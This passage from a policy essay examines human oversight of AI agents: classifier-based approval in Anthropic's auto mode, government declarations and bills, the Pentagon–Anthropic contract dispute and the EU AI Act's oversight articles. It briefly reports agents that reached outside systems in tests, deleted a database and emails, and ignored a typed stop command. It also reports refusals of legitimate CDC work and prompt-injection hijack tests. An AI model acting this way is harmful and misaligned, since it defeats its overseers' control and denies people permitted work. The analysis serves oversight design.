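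Many companies will keep the defaults, which Anthropic can change. The default rules that Willison copied in March stopped an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version of the code, because this bypasses review by a colleague. Auto mode now allows such pushes by default, though it still checks their content. There may be good reasons for the change, and a company that wants a person to approve pushes can add a rule. But a company that relied on the March default now has a looser policy that it didn't choose.

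Baum and colleagues warn that written agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a checklist without changing what the system does. To prevent this, they say, people must be able to express their reasons in the agenda, compare the agent's behaviour with it, and revise it quickly enough to affect what the agent does next. Their paper supports moving oversight earlier, but they think current agents probably do not meet these conditions. They conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until agents do.

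### Duties that belong to people

Critics reply that a model cannot perform a duty that the law gives to a person. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent "natural persons", meaning humans. A company could not comply by naming even a highly accurate classifier as the overseer.

This doesn't mean a human must approve every action. If the duty is to have someone who can understand the system, override it and stop it, that person can use a classifier as one of their tools, much as a security guard uses an alarm. The company would then have to show that the person has the time, information and authority to act on its results. But a classifier can't stand in for the human when a rule requires a particular person to approve a particular action. The company's policy requires the finance director to approve any payment above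 £10,000, so a classifier's approval would not satisfy it even if the classifier made fewer mistakes than the director.

The two kinds of duty differ less when an action is irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough when a company's risk assessment shows an unacceptable remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases it calls for ways to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before the action. Its examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions and changes to live databases.

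*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that real-time intervention is difficult because agents can act faster than people can follow. It adds that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen and specified the events that should trigger it. The speed of agents is a reason to delegate routine checks to software, but a policy written in advance may not cover everything that happens.

Delegated approval could also worsen the "moral crumple zone" problem, because the overseer may take the blame for an action they never saw. Baum and colleagues try to avoid this by separating the duty to explain from blame. The person who set the agenda owes an explanation to anyone the agent harmed, even if the person setting it did nothing wrong, and the provider owes one too if its safeguards failed. This seems fair when the person had a real chance to shape the agenda, but it is harder to defend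 for an employee who inherited the supplier's default rules and had no authority to change them.

### A supplier judging its own product

Anthropic makes the agent, the classifier and the default rules, and it ran or commissioned most of the tests of how well they work together. Its servers now also issue the verdicts in many sessions. A company that relied on all of this would trust one supplier to act, check the action and report how good the check is.

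Customers notice false alarms immediately but may never discover a miss, so a supplier has a commercial reason to tolerate more misses. The agent and classifier may also share blind spots, since both are Claude models. If both misunderstand an ambiguous request in the same way, the classifier's check adds little. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier makes the two judgements more independent, but it cannot remove habits that both models acquired in training.

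Outside tests help if they isolate the classifier's contribution. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Apollo's tests are more informative about the classifier because they measured what it missed.

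A human approver isn't fully independent either, because a developer who wants to finish a task has a reason to click "approve". Replacing a tired and self-interested person with a more accurate classifier can reduce harm, even if the agent's supplier also provides the classifier. That is an argument about safety, and it doesn't settle whether a human is overseeing the result.

For that, the company needs to be able to overrule the supplier's judgement. Auto mode allows this to a considerable extent. Administrators can switch it off or write deny rules, which the classifier cannot override because they apply before it considers an action. However, Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a developer's personal exception can override some of the organisation's other block rules, because the classifier combines the developer's settings with the organisation's.

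The company can also require a person to approve selected actions. In auto mode, an "ask" rule forces a permission prompt even if the classifier would have allowed the action. A company with a similar system for payments could let a classifier review routine purchases but send every payment above £10,000 to the finance director. Its records should show whether the director or the classifier approved each payment.

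## What can a government secure by declaration, law or contract?

A company can require the finance director's approval by changing its own payment software. A government that wants the same check usually has to get someone else to install it, by asking in a declaration, ordering it by law or negotiating for it as a customer. It can install the check itself only where it runs the agent.

### Burnham's four guardrails

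On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Nobody in particular has the job of making this true. A finance director who refuses a payment is stepping in, but so is an engineer who shuts down the agent after the money has gone.
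- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents. This guardrail at least identifies who must act, but "quick" could mean an hour or a month.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. It is unclear whether a developer would have to let them in.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good. No one could show that a particular company had broken this one.

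None of the four has a deadline or a penalty. Burnham wants to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until that November, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models.

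AISI had given Burnham reasons for urgency. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham's main concern was AI that builds its own successors with little or no human involvement. An agreement designed for that problem might do little about more ordinary failures, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

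The same announcement contains one measure with a time limit and a sanction. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. A firm could tell from the bill what to do on the day of an attack. But the bill is about cyberattacks, and its reporting rule applies only after one has happened. The government has promised only to review whether the new rules should cover its own services, although an attack had forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline the week before.

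Voluntary testing depends on what a company chooses to share. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes Stuart Harvey, a technology executive, who suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. That would be much stronger than voluntary testing, but it would need a law.

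### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control to which they agreed. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting them into practice, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

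| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
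| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is far more definite than Burnham's guardrails. In January, a journalist could ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. But most of the dates are for setting things up. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and the White House announced no deadline for finishing an audit. The January standards are "internal", and the auditor's reports go to the company's board.

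The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the initial announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord. But a week later, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force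 Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Kupor also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as ways to hold developers accountable.

The first layer applies most directly to an agent's individual actions. To ensure that a model never enters a system without permission, a company would need to block the attempt before the tool call runs. The signatories had reason to want this, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. But the Accord's opening also describes controls that promptly identify and resolve problems, and a company could do that after an intrusion.

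The Accord also applies only to the companies that signed it, so a business that uses an agent to pay its suppliers has promised nothing. An agent that used a valid credential to send £40,000 to a fraudster would not have hacked anything either.

### Why make a declaration at all?

Speed is one good reason, since the Accord's signatories agreed to have auditors three months after signing, whereas most of the strongest bill in Congress would take effect 18 months after it became law. During that time, companies and officials can find out which controls work before anyone writes them into a statute. El Cronista reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison is useful up to a point, but financial regulators could already inspect and penalise the banks they were working with, so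 the banks had a stronger reason to cooperate.

A declaration can also give auditors criteria to work with. An outside auditor cannot determine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" until someone writes down what the company intended. Once the January standards exist, the auditor can test the controls against them and report specific failures. A board that ignored such a report would have difficulty defending that decision if someone later sued the company.

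An agreement works best when outsiders can read it. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that allows the US government to review frontier models, the most advanced ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public could not see the framework. Customers and researchers cannot check whether a company keeps its promise if the wording is secret.

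Finally, a declaration may lead to a law. The Accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, have not signed the Accord. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation. The order followed, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. Congress is still debating the legislation.

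So governments and companies can both easily abandon a declaration. A declaration is most useful when it commits a particular organisation to something others can check by a certain date. The auditor deadline does this, unlike the guardrail about public confidence.

### The proposals in Congress

A law can compel a company that would rather not cooperate. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

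- The FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations for the testing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.
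- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The power to block a model is considerable, because it prevents every mistake the model would make in use. But the regulator has to make one decision about everything the model might later do. Suppose evaluators approve a model in March, and in June an agent built on it reads a forged email and requests a £40,000 payment to the wrong account. The regulator is not involved in that payment, so only the company, its bank or the model itself can stop it.

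Evaluations before release could still make unapproved payments rarer. For example, evaluators could measure how often a model breaks an approval rule under pressure from a customer, and refuse to approve models that do so too often. This would reduce failures across thousands of companies, most of which could not run such tests themselves, but it would not guarantee that a model handles any particular payment correctly.

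The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would apply after the loss. It might not help the company in the example, because the company chose to use the agent and so may not count as a third party. A supplier that went unpaid might have a better claim.

One provision of the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require frontier developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The centre could perhaps require a person to approve certain steps, though no software can test whether that person's oversight is "meaningful". Such a requirement would bring the law close to regulating individual actions inside an AI company.

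Other bills focus on systems already in use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. A shutdown could limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves for hours, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds. Switching off a whole model would also interrupt every customer using it properly, so officials would presumably hesitate to do it for one bad payment.

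The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, deals more directly with what individual agents do. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions fall within accepted uses. A company could use them to design its own checks.

Emergency powers have a high threshold. Under the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and since revised, the commerce secretary could have suspended a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Almost nothing a payment agent does would qualify as such a risk. The SAFE AI Act would also make emergency halting orders available almost immediately, well before its other measures took effect.

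None of these proposals is law. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so a bill might need enough votes to override a veto.

### When the government runs the system

A government department can build checks into the AI agents it runs itself. A minister may only need to instruct the department's staff to do this, even where imposing the same checks on private firms would require an Act of Parliament.

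The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a person to approve every shot. The appropriate judgment might be a commander's decision to switch on a ship's missile defense system in a particular place for a particular time or, for a strike on a building, a decision about that building.

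The directive's flexibility is sensible, since a person may be too slow to approve each missile interception. It also means that two officials can disagree about whether a weapon complies. Software cannot test for judgment, so someone has to decide, before the weapon is in use, what the operator must be able to see and do.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the department's purchasing rules require anyone to check this. They followed a hypothetical programme through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. The programme was to develop a system that combines images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets to a human operator. At each point, they asked whether the rules specified what officials should write down, review or decide.

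The guidance on five subjects was rated as explicit, partial or absent. Guidance on testing AI was explicit, provided officials also consulted supplementary documents. Guidance on human oversight was partial. The department has extensive principles about accountability, override and switching a system off, but the pathway's core instruction has "no fixed mechanism" for verifying that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before a programme leaves the planning phase. It does not require an oversight plan or a dedicated review. A programme manager could add both or leave the matter to the contractor.

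Lugo and Davis also followed ordinary flight-planning software through the same process and found the existing rules generally sufficient. A planner can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather, but an operator who receives a recommended target has to recognise when the system is outside the conditions in which it works well, and have a real ability to overrule it. The purchasing rules did not clearly require programmes to plan for these needs.

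The evidence is limited because one analyst did all the rating, the targeting programme was fictional, and the study covered planning, not how any real system performed. The study shows a gap in the rules but does not show that any weapon in use lacks an override. The gap looks fairly easy to close, because a senior official already has to approve a programme's move out of planning, and the department could require evidence of a working override before that approval. Lugo and Davis recommend making oversight a mandatory part of the planning documents for AI programmes.

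Governments can also secure a lot through contracts with suppliers. Lugo and Davis describe a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on buying AI, which supports contract terms for continued testing and monitoring, independent evaluation, and a return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. A buyer can require a new version of a model to meet a performance standard before it goes into use. These terms don't require an industry-wide law, and the buyer can refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't meet them.

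### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the two sides of a contract reversed these roles. The supplier wanted to restrict how the military used its AI, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

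Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the Pentagon held that private companies should not be able to constrain military action.

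Both arguments have merit. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to negotiate with a supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and it is not obliged to sell the model for a purpose it considers unsafe. "All lawful uses" also restricts autonomous weapons less than it sounds, because the department writes Directive 3000.09 and can revise it.

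In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

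A month after the order to stop using Claude, the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, which described Claude as deeply embedded in military systems.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful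 Retaliation* (2026). Lin also said the department could choose any AI supplier.

The other case concerned a separate designation under a different procurement law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

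Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work.

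### A promise in a contract and a block in the software

Anthropic's two restrictions could not have stopped anyone from using Claude in a prohibited way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had learned of the breach from a leak, it could have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models, but only after the surveillance had taken place.

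The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, has a much weaker safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This technical restriction took effect before Claude gave any answer, so nobody had to discover a breach or go to court. But a public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and it needed Anthropic and its partners to resolve the problem. A general relying on the same arrangement during a battle would have good reason to worry.

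That worry persuaded the appeals court in Washington. The majority noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks, and concluded that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department believed the contract allowed. But Lin emphasised that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the department has installed it. Both points can be true, because a developer can train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks and then be unable to alter it until supplying a new version.

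The options differ in what happens at the moment of use, and in who can later change the restriction:

| Restriction | What happens when someone attempts a prohibited use | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The term itself blocks nothing | Supplier and buyer, by agreement |
| Refusal trained into the model | The model may refuse, but not reliably | Supplier, in a new version |
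| Filter that the supplier controls | The filter can block the request if it recognises it | Supplier, at any time |
| Check in the buyer's own software | The check can block the action if it covers that route | Buyer, at any time |

For most AI agents that a government uses, the best option is to put the check in the government's own systems. A benefits office that wants a person to approve large payments should build that step into its payment system, where the supplier cannot remove it by updating a model. This is weaker when the restriction is meant to bind the government itself, because an agency that wants to carry out prohibited surveillance can switch off its own check. People outside the agency therefore have to be able to stop it or at least find out.

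A supplier could fill that role by keeping control of a technical restriction, but the September ruling makes this riskier. The majority held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that can block a military use, even for good reasons, may look more dangerous to the Pentagon than one that relies only on a promise. If the ruling stands, suppliers may have less reason to offer the restrictions that would work.

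An independent inspector could be a better outside check than the supplier. Claude Gov already records risk scores, and an inspector with security clearance could examine them alongside a sample of the prompts. The supplier would have no veto over a military operation, and the department would not be the only judge of whether it had kept its commitments. The inspector would usually discover a breach only afterwards, so for the gravest uses the contract could also require a second official, outside the unit using the model, to authorise access beforehand.

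## What do regulators require of human oversight, and what do they leave open?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as needing extra safeguards, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It gives duties to the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and to the deployer, which uses it. These duties are more specific than Burnham's guardrails, but none applies yet.

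They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Amendments that took effect on 27 July, six days earlier, postponed them (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). There are now two dates, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring.
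- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards and of the national bodies that would supervise and assess compliance.

### Which agents does the Act cover?

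Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that they are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, and much less on how capable it is or what it can damage.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts common agents by the rules that apply to them. An agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk, but one that reads invoices, sends them for approval and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The agent with the £40,000 invoice would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if the company were in the EU. The assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would most likely fall outside them too.

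Most of the Annex III list concerns decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a university place, a loan, a benefit or asylum. Losing a production database can hurt more people than one unfair rejection, but the people affected by these decisions usually have no say in how the system works, whereas PocketOS chose its own tools.

Annex III also covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The July amendments narrowed this category. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the text in the Official Journal excludes systems intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience. A water company's scheduling agent could therefore be excluded. But the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text also includes components whose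 failure endangers people or property, so the company could not rely on the agent's stated purpose alone.

Several other exclusions matter for agents:

- The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have been outside it even in Europe.
- It imposes no deployer duties on individuals who use an agent for purely personal purposes.
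- It does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, though it can apply to tests in real-world conditions.
- Article 6 exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption is not available if the system profiles people.

A company can also bring an agent into the high-risk category by changing the agent's purpose. If an employer uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider, with all the design duties that follow. Many employers would struggle to meet these duties because they did not build the assistant and may know little about how it was trained.

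Other rules still apply to agents outside the category. Providers may have to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must manage serious risks, but neither rule gives a finance director any role in a payment.

### What must a provider do before selling the system?

A company might sell employers an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails rejections to those at the bottom. From December 2027, the company will have to manage the agent's risks, document the agent and build in logging before selling it in the EU.

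The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the risk management duty, which requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The provider must then adopt measures against those risks and keep updating the analysis with data from real use.

Article 9 also puts the measures in order. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the recruitment agent, the provider could:

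- remove the tool for sending rejections, so that the agent can only draft them;
- keep the tool but hold each rejection until a recruiter releases it;
- let the agent send rejections and advise employers in the manual to check them.

This order of preference is the closest the general rules come to requiring a check before an action. The hold is simple to program, so a regulator could reasonably ask a provider that chose the manual why it had not built the hold. But Article 9 does not name a hold or any other mechanism. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider makes that judgement first.

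The provider also chooses much of the test. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act sets no figure for these thresholds, so one provider might accept wrongly rejecting one in 1,000 qualified applicants and another might accept one in 50.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to prepare technical documentation before release showing how the system complies. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that carry out independent assessments). They could object to a weak oversight design before it reaches hundreds of employers, but many providers of Annex III systems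 can assess their own compliance, so an authority may not read the documentation until after a complaint.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow its operation. For most high-risk systems, the article does not specify which events to record. The recruitment agent's log might show each ranking and email, but Article 12 does not expressly require it to show which recruiter approved a rejection or what was on the screen at the time.

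### What must the overseer be able to do?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list does not describe any software, but it is possible to work out what the recruitment agent would need:

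- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. The recruiter would need error rates for the kinds of application the agent handles, and a view across many cases. Someone who sees one rejection at a time has little chance of noticing that the agent rejects almost everyone with a career break.
- Remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy a literal reading. Given the evidence on reviewers, a serious provider would do more, for example by asking recruiters to record their own view before showing them the ranking.
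- Interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant 72, the recruiter has to know whether that is a probability, a percentile or a score with no fixed meaning, and which parts of the application produced it. The model's own explanation afterwards would be weak evidence of that.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The employer would need a way to process an application without the agent and a control for changing the ranking. It would also need a delay before rejections go out, because a recruiter can reverse a ranking but cannot make an applicant unread an email.
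- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The button has to act on the harness or the agent's credentials. Yue's typed messages showed what can happen when a stop command is only more text for the model. The provider also has to decide what a safe state is. If the agent stops after 200 of 400 rejections, the other 200 should remain on hold, and the recruiter needs a list of those already sent.

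The last two abilities can stop an action only if someone uses them in time, and PocketOS's agent would have been too fast for almost anyone to stop. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, but it requires a person's approval before an action only for one biometric use.

It also lets the provider choose whether to build oversight measures into the system, when that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could therefore build in the hold on rejections, or write in the instructions that a recruiter should review each one before it goes out. The written instruction, like an instruction to a model, works only if its recipient remembers and follows it.

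### Who has to do the overseeing?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter given this role must therefore be allowed to overturn a rejection and be trained to understand the scores. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions for using the agent, so the provider's sentence about reviewing rejections has legal force.

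Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per person. One employer might ask a recruiter to review 50 rejections a day, while another employer might ask for 5,000. An authority could argue that a recruiter reviewing 5,000 lacks the "necessary support", and that seems right, but the law contains no figure for the authority to cite.

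Some of the deployer's duties begin only when there is a sign of trouble. An employer with reason to think that the agent presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Suspending the agent can prevent later unfair rejections, but not the ones that revealed the problem. The employer must also notice the problem first, and one purpose of the logs is to help it do so. It must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

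The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. An applicant who knows this can ask questions that a recruiter under pressure might not ask.

A regulator can easily check that a stop button exists and that someone's job description mentions oversight, but checking whether the oversight is effective is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists are simple but may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. A complete checklist would be endless, because it could always specify more details, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the assessment.

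*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into activities an assessor could carry out. It classifies each as a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. For resilience and security, it includes tests such as putting the system under extreme load and having people attack it. For human oversight, all seven activities it lists are controls, including confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that the logs are tamper-evident.

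An employer could pass all seven while its recruiters approved every rejection without reading it. The obvious missing test is to plant some clearly wrong rejections and count how many the recruiters catch. Article 14 does not expressly require this test, and a company that expects a bad result has little incentive to run it voluntarily. But the article does not prevent a provider or an authority from running it, and the duty to ensure "effective" oversight is a good reason to do so.

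### When two people must confirm a match

The Act is far stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually by comparing a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

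Suppose a transport company uses cameras to match passengers to a list of people banned from its trains, in a country where the law allows such a system. A guard may not remove a passenger because of a match until two trained people have each checked it. The provider's oversight measures must "ensure" that this human-in-the-loop check happens before the guard acts, which is a stronger requirement than making it possible for somebody to intervene.

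Article 12 also sets stricter logging rules. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which images produced a match, and who verified the result. If the company also recorded when the guard acted, an inspector could check whether two people had confirmed the match first.

The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. It also does not guarantee that the two checks are careful, since two inattentive people can separately confirm the same wrong match.

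The largest gap is the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A mistaken match in these areas can lead to arrest or refusal of entry, so the exception covers some of the uses in which a second opinion is most valuable. The wording does not limit the exception to emergencies. There is a good argument for exempting urgent cases, such as a search for an armed suspect, because waiting for a second trained reviewer could lead to deaths.

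Under a separate rule in Article 26, police must still ask for permission to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must ask beforehand, or within 48 hours at the latest, and the request must go to a judicial authority or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. They do not need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

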